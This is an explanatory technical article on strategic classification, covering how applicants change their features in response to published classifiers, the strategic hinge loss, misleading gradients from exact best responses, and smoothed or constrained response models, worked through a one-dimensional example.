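# Differentiable models of how people respond to a classifier

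## What happens when people respond to a published classifier?

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, and an institution trains one on past cases whose class it already knows. Banks use classifiers to decide on loans, and universities and employers use them to decide whom to admit or hire. Applicants often know something about the rule and act on that knowledge. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) mentions creditworthy borrowers in the United States who open a certain number of credit lines within a certain period just to raise their credit scores. The classifier thus causes the records that reach the bank to differ from those used to train it.

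Strategic classification is the problem of learning a classifier when people know its rule and can spend money or effort changing their features to get a favourable result. One family of methods includes a mathematical model of people's responses in the training procedure, so the choice of classifier depends partly on the behaviour it is predicted to cause.

### The loan case in symbols

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) uses the example of a bank that wants to lend only to people who will repay. The bank is the learner, the institution that trains and publishes the classifier. For each applicant, it has a list of numbers $x$, called features, such as income, existing debts and number of credit cards. The bank wants to predict the label $y$, which is whether the applicant will repay. The classifier $f_\theta$, which has adjustable parameters $\theta$,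 combines the features into one number, the score, and accepts the applicant if the score reaches a threshold.

Once the rule is public, an applicant with features $x$ can change them to $x'$ at a cost $c(x, x')$, which stands for money, time and trouble. Let acceptance be worth $\gamma$ to the applicant, and let $f_\theta(x')$ equal 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. An applicant who does as well as possible then chooses

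$$\Delta(x;\theta) = \arg\max_{x'} \; \big[\gamma f_\theta(x') - c(x, x')\big],$$

that is, the features $x'$ at which the expression in brackets is largest. This is the best response. Someone who would pass anyway stays put. Someone who would fail looks for the cheapest features that pass, moves there if the cost is below $\gamma$, and otherwise does nothing. Nobody goes halfway, since half the journey costs something and gains nothing. The best response is one example of a response map, a function that gives a person's new features from the old features and the published classifier. Other response maps could describe people who misjudge the rule or make a partial effort.

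To compare classifiers the learner needs a loss function $\ell$, which puts a number on how bad a decision is. The simplest one gives 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The strategic risk is the expected loss after people have responded:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(\Delta(x;\theta)),\, y\big)\big].$$

With the simplest loss, this is the share of people the learner misclassifies. Ordinary training minimises the same expression with $x$ in place of $\Delta(x;\theta)$, which assumes that people don't change their features in response to the classifier. The classical model keeps the label $y$ fixed, so people can change their features but not whether they will repay. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes this assumption as often too restrictive.

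### A population on a line

In a small example, each person has a single feature, a score $x$, distributed uniformly from −2 to 2. A person is qualified if $x$ is at least 0. The learner publishes a threshold $t$ and accepts everyone whose score, after any change, is at least $t$. A person gains 1 from being accepted and loses an amount equal to the distance they move their score.

The threshold $t = 0$ would make no errors if nobody could move, but everyone within distance 1 below $t$ moves up to exactly $t$. (A person at distance exactly 1 gains nothing either way, and a single point on the line has zero probability.) So everyone whose original score was at least $t - 1$ passes. At $t = 0$, this includes everyone who started between −1 and 0. They are a quarter of the population and none of them is qualified, so the error is 1/4. At $t = 1$, only people who started at 0 or above pass, so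 the error is 0.

The same reasoning gives the error for any $t$. Acceptance starts at an original score of $t - 1$ when it should start at 0, and each unit of the line holds a quarter of the people, so the error is $|t - 1|/4$ for $t$ between −1 and 3. The error is 1/2 when $t$ is below −1, because everyone passes, and also when $t$ is above 3, because nobody does.

| Threshold $t$ | Original scores of those who move | Error if nobody moved | Error after people respond |
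|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 to −1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | −1/2 to 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The threshold that looks best on the original data is therefore a poor one to publish. Milli and colleagues proved a more general version of the upward shift. When features that go with a better outcome are harder to reach, the most accurate threshold after people respond is never lower than the most accurate one before they respond.

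The example also shows that the best response is a strong assumption. After people respond to $t = 1$, nobody has a score between 0 and 1, and a quarter of the population sits at exactly 1. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, proved that best responses of this kind always produce such a break in the data unless nobody moves at all. In American credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for their best rates, they found a distribution that appeared continuous. Lenders may use other information and different cutoffs, so this is evidence against the simple model of a single threshold and perfectly calculating borrowers, but weaker evidence about whether borrowers respond at all. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) also cites recent evidence that people depart substantially from the rational response.

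### The learner moves first

The learner first commits to a rule without knowing who will apply. Applicants see the rule, change their features if doing so leaves them better off, and submit them. The learner then applies the announced rule. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with the learner as leader and the applicants as followers. The learner can work out in advance how applicants would respond to each possible rule and choose the one that leads to the best outcome for itself. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, surveys the field in these terms and notes that most of the literature assumes people know the rule in full, though real applicants seldom do.

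Brückner and Scheffer (2011) applied this order of play to spam filtering in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. They had earlier studied a version in which the email provider and the sender choose simultaneously, but that assumption fails if the sender can probe the filter first, as spammers often can. In the 2011 game, the provider first picks the weights $w$ of a linear filter. The senders, treated as one player, then rewrite their messages to lower their own loss, with a penalty equal to the squared distance between the old and new messages.

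Training a classifier to anticipate people's responses gives one minimisation nested inside another. Such problems are hard in general, even when all their objectives and constraints are linear. Brückner and Scheffer avoided this difficulty by giving the sender a smooth, convex loss. Each message then moves in the direction of the classifier's weight vector $w$, and a single differentiable equation determines how far. This reduces the two nested problems to one, for which a standard solver can find a local optimum.

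They tested the idea on four email collections. They trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000, repeated this 20 times, and measured performance on the later mail in order of arrival. The version with a logistic loss for the sender did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. The methods performed about equally on the collection that covered only a few months. Because no spammer had ever faced these filters, the experiment does not test the model of how spammers respond. It is evidence that anticipating an opponent helps as spam changes over the years, whatever the cause of the change.

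### What Hardt and colleagues proved

Most later work adopts the formulation in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which has two players, called Jury and Contestant. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, and Contestant wants to pass without too much effort or expense. In the paper's opening example, a school finds that the number of books in a household predicts success and announces that it will count them, so parents can fill an attic with unread books.

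Their main theorem needs a particular kind of cost, which they call separable:

$$c(x, x') = \max\{0,\; c_2(x') - c_1(x)\}.$$

Roughly, the cost of moving to a new state is the price of that state minus the value of what a person already has. Someone with 50 books who wants 100 pays for 50 more. There must also be a free option, so that everyone can stay honest at no cost.

With such costs the problem shrinks to the choice of one number. Whatever rule Jury publishes, a rejected person cares only about the cheapest state that it accepts. Two rules with the same cheapest accepted state therefore let in the same people, and Jury loses nothing by considering only rules of the form "accept if $c_2(x)$ is at least some threshold". The algorithm tries thresholds on the labelled examples as if nobody could move, keeps the one with the fewest errors, and raises it by the most that anyone will pay.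 On the line this means taking 0 and adding 1, which gives $t = 1$. (A cost equal to distance is not separable as it stands, because moving down also costs something. But nobody on the line wants to move down, so making downward moves free changes no one's behaviour.)

Hardt and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, this procedure has a high probability of coming as close as one likes to the best accuracy that any published rule could reach against best responses. It runs in polynomial time, even when the true rule belongs to a class that is computationally hard to learn. But the best achievable accuracy may itself be low if a feature is easy to change and little else separates good applicants from bad ones.

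For general costs, Hardt and colleagues showed that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. This holds even when the cost is an ordinary distance and Jury knows everybody's true label. Acceptance is worth 2 in their set-up, and their proof uses only two distances, 1.5 and 2.5. Each person therefore has a fixed list of others worth imitating, and choosing whom to accept becomes as hard as solving a logical puzzle. In the intermediate case, where the cost is the minimum of $k$ separable costs, their algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with $k$. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the global optimum as computationally intractable.

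Hardt and colleagues also ran an experiment on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. They assigned the costs by hand and deliberately made the true cost different from the one their algorithm assumed. The algorithm still classified more accurately than a standard linear classifier, even with a small amount of gaming. The researchers simulated the gaming by computing how spammers would respond.

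People's responses can also affect how many examples the learner needs. They do no harm when the classifier is a threshold on a line, because a threshold at $t$ acts like a threshold at $t - 1$ on the original scores. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, showed that this does not hold for all rules. They built a family of rules on the line, each of which accepts a few isolated points, that is very easy to learn while people stay still. Once everyone can move a fixed distance, a whole interval of people can reach each accepted point, and no finite number of examples is enough to learn the family. This family is contrived, and the same paper proves that rules remain learnable when arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms suffice to describe both the rules and the costs of moving. That covers linear classifiers and common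 neural networks.

### A warning about units

Papers assign different values to acceptance. Hardt and colleagues, like Levanon and Rosenfeld, label people −1 and 1, so passing is worth 2 and people will accept a cost of up to 2 to pass. Milli and colleagues use 0 and 1, so passing is worth 1. Jagadeesan and colleagues write the value as $\gamma$, as does Podimata, who sets it to 1 unless she says otherwise.

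The value of acceptance affects how far people move. If acceptance is worth $\gamma$, the error on the line is $|t - \gamma|/4$ for $t$ between $\gamma - 2$ and $\gamma + 2$, so the best threshold is $\gamma$. The threshold $t = 1$ has no error when acceptance is worth 1, but it has an error of 1/4 when acceptance is worth 2. With acceptance worth 2, everybody passes at $t = 0$. Anyone who takes a threshold or a cost coefficient from one paper and uses it in another has to rescale it first.

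### Putting the response into the training objective

Raising a threshold by a known amount works when the cost is separable and the learner knows it. Levanon and Rosenfeld complain that methods in this field tend to fit one narrow setting and break when the setting changes. They wanted something that works with modern classifiers and many kinds of cost, and their proposal is to put the response map straight into the quantity that training minimises. For $n$ past applicants with features $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the learner looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

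$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(\Delta(x_i;\theta)),\, y_i\big).$$

This is the strategic risk, estimated from a sample. The parameters appear in it twice because they determine both how people change their features and how the classifier labels the changed features.

The usual way to minimise such an expression is gradient descent. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The computer shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many times. This doesn't work with a plain count of errors, because the count stays flat as the threshold moves and jumps only when the threshold passes somebody, so its gradient is always zero or undefined. Learners therefore train on a surrogate loss, a substitute that changes gradually. A common one is the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - yz)$, where $y$ is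 1 for a qualified person and −1 for an unqualified one, and $z$ is the score measured from the threshold. A qualified applicant with $z = 2$ adds nothing to the loss, one with $z = 0.5$ adds 0.5, and one with $z = -1$ adds 2.

A surrogate smooths the judgement but leaves the response as abrupt as before, so the gradient still needs care. Suppose training still reaches $t = 1$ on the line. The error there is zero, but only because a quarter of the applicants, all of them qualified, make the effort to move. If they stayed where they were, the classifier would wrongly reject them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways to lower a loss when predictions affect the people they concern: learning, which fits the population as it is, and steering, which shifts the population to where the loss is smaller. The objective above rewards both equally, so what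 does a learner that minimises it do to people?

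## Why does the exact best response give a misleading gradient?

Gradient descent can only find the classifier that the objective favours if its gradients point the right way. When the model uses people's exact best responses, the computed gradients may not, because acceptance is a step: an applicant gains nothing below the threshold and the full value of acceptance at or above it. The usual way to differentiate the solution of a maximisation problem relies on the slope being zero at the maximum, but everyone who moves ends up at the threshold, where the slope is undefined.

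### Two effects of a small change

Take an unqualified applicant on the line with an original score of −1/2. If the threshold $t$ is below −1/2, she passes without moving. If $t$ is between −1/2 and 1/2, she moves to exactly $t$, so her new score rises with the threshold. Once $t$ goes above 1/2, acceptance is no longer worth the move, so she stays where she is and her new score drops from 1/2 back to −1/2.

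A small rise in the threshold gradually shifts where movers land, but it also changes who moves, and that change is a jump. For this reason, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, describe the best response as typically discontinuous and non-differentiable.

They split the derivative of one person's loss into two parts. In the example, with $x'$ for the person's score after responding, it is

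$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'}\,\frac{dx'}{dt}.$$

The first term is the direct derivative, which holds the person's score fixed. The second is the indirect derivative, which comes from the person moving. Their sum is the total gradient.

Suppose the hinge loss is applied to the score measured from the threshold, $x' - t$. A mover lands at $x' = t$, so the loss is 1 for any $t$, whether or not the person is qualified. The direct derivative of $1 - y(x' - t)$ with respect to $t$ is $y$, and the indirect derivative is $-y$, because $x'$ rises one for one with $t$. These cancel, so movers contribute nothing to the gradient. The same thing happens with many features and with other losses. A linear classifier gives every mover a score of exactly zero, whatever its weights, so any loss that depends only on the score is constant for them.

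For $t$ between 0 and 1, the population falls into three groups.

- People below $t - 1$ are unqualified and stay where they are. They fail by more than 1, so their loss is 0.
- People between $t - 1$ and $t$ move. They are a quarter of the population and each has a loss of 1.
- People above $t$ are qualified and pass without moving. The quarter of the population between $t$ and $t + 1$ has an average loss of 1/2, and anyone higher has none.

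The expected loss is $1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8$ for every $t$ in this range, while the true error falls from 1/4 to 0. Even perfect minimisation of this objective would therefore not favour $t = 1$ over $t = 0$.

Gradient descent does worse than that. The gradients of the first two groups sum to zero. In the third group, the people just above the threshold, who make up a quarter of the population, each have a gradient of +1, because raising the threshold reduces their distance above it. The average gradient over the whole population is therefore +1/4. Descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers $t$, away from the best threshold.

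### The missing jump

The true slope of the expected loss is 0, but the average of the individual gradients is +1/4, so the individual gradients miss a contribution of −1/4. For example, if 1,000 people are spaced evenly along the line, 0.004 apart, and the threshold rises slowly from 0, the average loss climbs at a rate of 1/4 as long as nobody changes their decision. Every 0.004, one more unqualified person gives up and their loss drops from 1 to 0, which lowers the average by 0.001. The average also climbs by 0.001 between drops, so the climbs and drops cancel overall, but a gradient computed at any single threshold includes only the climb.

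In the full population, the drops add up to a steady contribution, the jump term. The lower edge of the group that moves, at $t - 1$, rises as fast as the threshold. It passes people at a rate of 1/4 per unit increase in the threshold, and each person's loss falls from 1 to 0, so the jump term is $1/4 \times (0 - 1) = -1/4$. The upper edge, at $t$, adds nothing, because people there have a loss of 1 whether they move to pass or pass without moving.

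Between $t = 1$ and $t = 2$, the people who give up are qualified. The classifier now wrongly rejects them, which raises their loss from 1 to 2, so the jump term is +1/4. The average of the individual gradients is +1/4 on both sides of $t = 1$. Only the jump term changes sign there, because only it depends on whether the people who are about to give up should pass. Ordinary differentiation omits the jump term, so it can't locate the best threshold.

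The edge is a single point with zero probability, but it can still affect the gradient of an average because it moves as the parameters change, and the range it moves across has nonzero probability. *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (Lee, Yu and Yang, 2018) proves this for models in Bayesian statistics, which often contain "if" statements that switch from one formula to another. The true gradient of such a model's objective is the average gradient inside the regions where each formula applies, plus a second term from the boundaries between them. In the paper's one-parameter counterexample, the gradient without the boundary term is zero at $\theta = 0$, while the true gradient is about −4.2.

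*Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) points out that a point where the estimated gradient vanishes need not be a critical point of the original problem, let alone an optimum. This happens in the example on the line if descent pushes the threshold below 0. Some unqualified people then pass without moving, and their gradients pull the threshold back up. For $t$ between −1 and 0, the average of the individual gradients is $(1 + 2t)/4$, which is zero at $t = -1/2$. Descent settles there, with an error of 3/8 and an expected hinge loss of 7/16. A learner that started at $t = 0$, with an error of 1/4 and an expected hinge loss of 3/8, would have made both worse by following its gradients.

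### Every margin becomes zero

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) found the same difficulty by studying margins in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*. The paper is mainly about a broader model, in which people act on the utility they perceive, but that model includes the loan case.

When several straight boundaries separate two classes perfectly, a standard choice is the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Classifiers with large margins tend to do well on new cases, and the hinge loss is a softened form of the same idea. What Levanon and Rosenfeld call the naive approach adapts this idea by replacing each person's features with their features after the response. People who change their features no more than necessary land exactly on the boundary, so the margin is zero as soon as one person moves.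 All the classifiers that separate the classes and cause some movement are therefore tied.

The naive hinge loss has a matching defect. Plotted against a person's original score, it is flat across everyone who moves. Levanon and Rosenfeld attribute this to the naive loss treating the moved features as fixed and ignoring where the person started. In one dimension, an applicant who moved up by 0.1 and an applicant who moved up by 0.9 both end at exactly $t$ and have the same loss. If the threshold rose slightly, the first could still pass easily, but the second would be close to giving up.

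### Removing the argmax

Their remedy is to go back to the original features and ask who will pass. Let a linear classifier with weights $w$ accept when $w \cdot x \ge 0$, where the product adds up the features times their weights (the intercept is left out for brevity). Acceptance is worth 2, and moving costs the straight-line distance. A rejected person is at a distance of $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$ from the boundary, where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector. Those within a distance of 2 move there and pass. Counting the people who pass without moving, a person therefore passes exactly when $w \cdot x + 2\|w\| \ge 0$. The term $2\|w\|$ is the most that anyone can profitably add to their score. Putting this expression where the hinge loss normally has the score gives the strategic hinge:

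$$\max\{0,\; 1 - y\,(w \cdot x + 2\|w\|)\}.$$

The formula no longer contains the response map or its argmax. It represents people's behaviour only through the term $2\|w\|$, which changes smoothly with the weights as long as they are not all zero. The strategic margin follows in the same way. It is the distance from a person's original features to the boundary shifted by 2, which separates those who will pass from those who won't.

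Levanon and Rosenfeld also show that the strategic hinge equals the naive hinge with a correction for how much farther people could have moved. The correction raises a mover's score from zero by $\|w\|$ for each unit of distance left over from the maximum of 2. Someone who reached the boundary with a short move therefore counts as passing safely, while someone who moved nearly the full distance counts as barely passing. This restores the information about how far each person moved, which was lost when all movers scored zero at the boundary.

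On the line, acceptance is worth 1 and the weight on the score is 1, so the strategic hinge is $\max\{0, 1 - y(x - t + 1)\}$. This is the ordinary hinge loss on the original scores with a threshold of $t - 1$. For $t$ between 0 and 2, its expected value is $(1 + (t - 1)^2)/4$, and the minimum is at $t = 1$.

| Threshold $t$ | Error after people respond | Naive hinge | Average of individual gradients, naive hinge | Strategic hinge | Gradient of strategic hinge |
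|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 3/8 | 7/16 | 0 | 3/4 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | +1/4 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | +1/4 | 5/16 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/8 | +1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3/2 | 1/8 | 5/8 | +1/4 | 5/16 | +1/4 |

The strategic hinge is still 1/4 at $t = 1$, where the error is zero, because any hinge loss is also positive for people classified correctly by a narrow margin. But its gradient is negative when $t < 1$ and positive when $t > 1$, so gradient descent reaches the right threshold from either side.

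The answer is the naive threshold of 0 plus 1, the largest gain people can make at a cost they will accept. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* proves that this pattern holds more generally when costs add up feature by feature. With such costs, people who move put all their effort into the one feature that raises the score most per unit of cost. The learner can then take the best ordinary linear classifier and raise its threshold by the largest gain people can make in this way at a cost they will accept. The result is optimal among linear classifiers with no negative weights, the class that the theorem covers.

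### How much the strategic hinge solves

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, extend the strategic hinge to a wide family of costs. They replace $2\|w\|$ with the largest rise in score that a person can achieve under the given cost, which they compute using the dual norm of $w$. The correction then gives more weight to features that are less costly to change. They also prove that the expected strategic hinge is never smaller than the strategic risk measured as an error rate, so reducing the hinge lowers an upper bound on that error rate.

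Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that the loss is not convex, so descent may in principle stop at a local minimum. Convexity fails because the correction for qualified people is $-2\|w\|$, which is concave. They restore convexity by adding a penalty on the dual norm of the weights, with a coefficient at least as large as the share of qualified people in the population.

The learner has a simpler option when there is one known cost and the intercept $b$ is free. The score is then $w \cdot x + b + 2\|w\|$, and substituting $b' = b + 2\|w\|$ turns the loss into the ordinary hinge loss in $w$ and $b'$, which is convex. The learner can therefore train as if nobody moved and afterwards subtract $2\|w\|$ from the intercept. This shift is the only adjustment needed for strategic behaviour, as it was for Hardt and colleagues with separable costs. The shortcut fails if training also penalises the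 intercept, or if the learner has to guard against several possible costs at once, since each would require a different shift.

The learner must also know how large the shift should be. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any two different costs in their family, there is a population on which each cost allows a perfect classifier, but a classifier that is perfect under one cost misclassifies half the people under the other. They constructed this population as a worst case, so it rules out a general guarantee, but we can learn little from it about how much a typical mistake would matter.

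Levanon and Rosenfeld bound the error on new people after they respond to the classifier. With high probability, this error is at most the average strategic hinge loss on the training sample plus an allowance for chance. The allowance grows with the size of the weights and of the features, and shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. In the loan case, it is nearly the same as the allowance for ordinary classification, except that the distance people can move is added to the size of the features. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld later found that the proof had dropped a nonzero term. Their corrected bound includes this term, and the allowance still shrinks at the same rate.

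Levanon and Rosenfeld compared the naive hinge with the strategic hinge on small synthetic data sets with two features. They drew 25 training points and 1,250 test points from each distribution, trained on growing portions of the training data, and averaged the results over 30 runs. On the easy data, where the two classes lay far apart, both losses came close to the best achievable accuracy, but the strategic hinge needed fewer examples. On the hard data, the centres of the classes were 4.5 apart instead of 11, and people could move by up to 2. The naive hinge never reached the best achievable accuracy on this data. It also did poorly on the training data, which rules out overfitting and suggests that the optimisation failed.

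These results fit the analysis, but they don't isolate the effect of the jump term. The exact response has a simple formula in this setting but isn't differentiable, so the researchers had to use a smooth approximation of it in the naive method. The experiment therefore compares the strategic hinge with one particular smoothed version of the naive hinge. The simulated people also moved according to the rule used to derive the strategic hinge, which made the test especially favourable to it.

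Its main limitation is that it applies only to linear classifiers. The derivation needs a formula for how far each person is from being accepted, and such a formula exists when the boundary is flat. A neural network's boundary is curved, and even finding the nearest accepted point can be hard. Levanon and Rosenfeld define a more general version, based on the distance to the nearest starting point from which a person would get the opposite decision. It allows for other cost functions and for people who want something other than acceptance, but it still assumes a linear classifier, and they expect it to be hard to optimise without special structure. Four years later, Geary and colleagues still report little progress for non-linear models in general.

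Linear classifiers can also lose the advantage if people don't know exactly which one they face. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the learner announce a set of possible classifiers and keep the true one private. Cautious applicants then move only if they can satisfy every classifier in the set. Each classifier has a flat boundary, but the region that all of them accept has corners. The strategic hinge becomes intractable, so Hikri and Rosenfeld train on a relaxed version.

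When no such formula exists, the learner has to differentiate through the response, usually by replacing the best response with a smoothed one.

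## How do smoothed responses and optimisation layers supply a usable gradient?

A learner can avoid the jumps in the best response by making the reward rise gradually, by rewarding people for their score instead of the decision, by treating acceptance as a constraint that people meet at the lowest cost, or by letting each person respond to a slightly different rule. Each method gives a derivative, but some of these derivatives omit the effect of people who start or stop moving.

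Several of these methods need a curved cost function, so from here on the cost of moving along the line is the square of the distance. Acceptance is still worth 1, so the same people move as before and $t = 1$ still produces no errors.

### A sigmoid in place of the step

Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1:

$$\sigma_\tau(z) = \tfrac12\sqrt{(z/\tau + 1)^2 + 1} \;-\; \tfrac12\sqrt{(z/\tau - 1)^2 + 1}.$$

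Here $z$ is the score minus the threshold. The temperature $\tau$ controls how gradual the rise is, and the curve approaches the step as $\tau$ shrinks. People in the model choose the features $x'$ that maximise $\sigma_\tau(w \cdot x' + b) - c(x, x')$.

They chose this sigmoid because it is the sum of a convex function (the first square root) and a concave one (the second, with its minus sign). Standard solvers can reliably maximise a concave function, and subtracting a convex cost keeps it concave. The convex-concave procedure makes the whole objective concave by replacing the convex part with its tangent, starting at the person's original features. It solves this concave problem, takes a new tangent at the solution, and repeats until the features stop changing. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so no step leaves the person worse off. In the experiments, most runs converged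 within five steps.

For the backward pass, Levanon and Rosenfeld solve the last concave problem with a differentiable convex solver, which also computes how the solution changes with the classifier's parameters. The whole calculation then works like another neural network layer that takes in the original features and outputs the changed ones.

On the line, we can find the derivative by hand. Let $U(z) = \tfrac12\sigma_\tau(z)$ be the smoothed reward, halved so that acceptance is worth 1. At the person's optimum the slope of the reward equals the marginal cost, so $U'(x' - t) = 2(x' - x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ gives

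$$\frac{dx'}{dt} = \frac{-U''}{2 - U''}.$$

The denominator is positive at a maximum, so the sign of $U''$ determines which way people move. Above the threshold the reward curve flattens, so $U''$ is negative and people follow a rising threshold upwards. Below it the curve steepens, so $U''$ is positive and people fall back, because the steep part of the curve has moved away from them. With exact best responses, they fall back in a single jump. The sigmoid spreads this jump over many people, so the gradient contains a diluted form of the jump term. The backward pass must also differentiate the tangent in the last concave problem, because the tangent depends on $t$. Holding the tangent fixed would make everyone appear to follow the threshold up.

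The smoothing makes the modelled response less accurate. On the line, at $\tau = 1$, which Levanon and Rosenfeld used for training, only people within 0.18 of the threshold cross it. At $\tau = 0.2$ people within 0.55 cross, and no temperature raises this distance above about 0.63, although people who respond exactly cross from as far away as 1. At high temperatures, the reward rises too gently to justify a long move. At low temperatures, someone far below the threshold is on a nearly flat part of the curve, and the procedure stops at the first small peak it reaches because it guarantees only a local maximum. Some people's responses then jump again as the threshold changes, and the derivative misses those jumps.

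These figures assume that the score has a weight of 1. Multiplying the weights and intercept by five leaves every decision unchanged, but it has the same effect on the modelled response as dividing the temperature by five. Real applicants who care only about the decision would not react to this rescaling.

The layer also requires a convex cost and a score that is linear in whatever people can change. Features that nobody can change may pass through any neural network before they enter the score. Alternatively, the model can treat people as directly changing the network's internal representation of their features, which makes sense only if its dimensions correspond to things that people can alter at a known cost.

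### How accurate the layer was

Levanon and Rosenfeld repeated the spam experiment of Hardt and colleagues with a cost that mixed a linear and a quadratic part. A classifier trained as if nobody would respond was 81% accurate when nobody did, but only about 54% accurate once people responded, on data where guessing gives 50%. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, which assumed a purely linear cost, reached about 69% when the quadratic part was close to zero and fell to 50% as that part grew. Training with the response layer restored accuracy to about 80% when the quadratic part made up at least a fifth of the cost. The layer had the advantage of training with the cost function used in the test, since the older algorithm can't handle that function.

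They also predicted bankruptcy from the histories of 422 firms, each with up to 14 time steps. A recurrent neural network summarised the earlier steps, and a firm could change its features only at the last step, so the score stayed linear in the features it could change. The model with the layer was roughly 15 percentage points more accurate than a network that ignored the response, at every history length. With at least two steps of history, it nearly matched that network's accuracy when no firm changed its features.

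Three further tests used synthetic data with two features and changed what the learner knew about the cost or could do about it.

- **Unknown cost.** The learner believed that moving cost four times as much as it did. Training on this belief gave 74% accuracy. Training against the worst case in a range of costs that included the true one gave 91%, and knowing the true cost gave about 100%.
- **Restricted movement.** People could move only along a curve that the learner did not know. A learner that assumed free movement in every direction was 52% accurate, well below the 89% of one that assumed no movement at all. A learner that first estimated the curve from the data, and then let people move along its tangents, reached 98%.
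- **A cost the learner can change.** A bank that issues credit cards can partly decide how hard it is to get one. With the original cost, the best classifier was 72% accurate. When the learner chose the cost and the classifier together, it reached 97%.

The second test is a warning, because the wrong model of movement did more harm than having no model.

These experiments simulated all the responses. The people in the test data moved according to the same smoothed formula as in training, but with a temperature of 0.2 instead of 1. The results therefore show that the optimisation works when the learner's model is nearly right, but not how closely the model matches real applicants.

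### Following the score instead of the decision

A simpler method removes the step altogether and lets people maximise their score minus the cost of moving. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the original *Performative Prediction* paper, used this response in a credit simulation. With a linear score and a quadratic cost, it is

$$x' = \arg\max_{x'} \Big[w \cdot x' + b - \tfrac{1}{2\varepsilon}\|x' - x\|^2\Big] = x + \varepsilon w,$$

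where a larger $\varepsilon$ makes moving cheaper. (In their simulation the score predicts default, so people want to lower it and the sign is reversed.) Everyone moves by the same vector, wherever they started. The forward pass is one addition. In the backward pass, the derivative of each changed feature with respect to its own weight is $\varepsilon$, and the derivative with respect to the intercept is zero.

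On the line, everyone moves up by 1/2. If $t = 1$, someone at −2 moves but stays far below the threshold, and someone at 2 moves although they would have passed anyway. Raising the threshold doesn't change who moves or how far. Under this model, the best threshold is $t = 1/2$, which cancels the shift but gives an error of 1/8 if people actually make exact best responses. Doubling the scale of the score would double everyone's move and make $t = 1$ look best, although rescaling doesn't change the classifier's decisions.

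Perdomo and colleagues were studying when repeated retraining converges, and their theory requires that a small change in the classifier change people's features by only a limited amount. This response meets that requirement because the same person's responses to two classifiers differ by exactly $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the classifiers' weights on the changeable features.

A neural network usually has no such formula, so the learner finds the response by gradient ascent on the score minus the cost. Geary and colleagues call this the gradient response. They plotted it for a linear classifier and saw two kinds of error. Some people went well past the boundary, at a higher cost than necessary, and others fell short even though they could have passed at an acceptable cost.

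### The cheapest way to pass

Geary and colleagues keep the decision and write the search for the cheapest features $z$ that pass as a constrained problem:

$$\min_z \; c(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_\theta(z) \ge \delta, \quad c(x, z) \le B.$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the score measured from the threshold, $\delta$ is a small positive margin, and $B$ is the value of acceptance, which is 2 in their papers and 1 on the line. If the score and the cost are smooth, this problem has no step functions, so gradient methods can work on it.

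The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for each broken constraint. The first constraint is broken when $\delta - h_\theta(z)$ is positive and the second when $c(x, z) - B$ is positive, so

$$\mathcal{L} = c(x, z) + \mu_1\big(\delta - h_\theta(z)\big) + \mu_2\big(c(x, z) - B\big), \qquad \mu_1, \mu_2 \ge 0.$$

The forward pass alternates between lowering $\mathcal{L}$ by changing $z$ and raising it by changing the multipliers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. While a constraint is broken, its multiplier grows and pushes $z$ towards meeting it.

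The 2026 paper prints the first penalty with the opposite sign, as $\mu_1(h_\theta(z) - \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the margin. That sign would penalise passing, so rejected people would stay where they were. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, an earlier workshop paper by Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), has the correct sign. In a plotted example in both papers, the method reproduced the exact best response to a linear classifier, so the later formula is probably a misprint. The misprint also affects the published expression for the indirect derivative.

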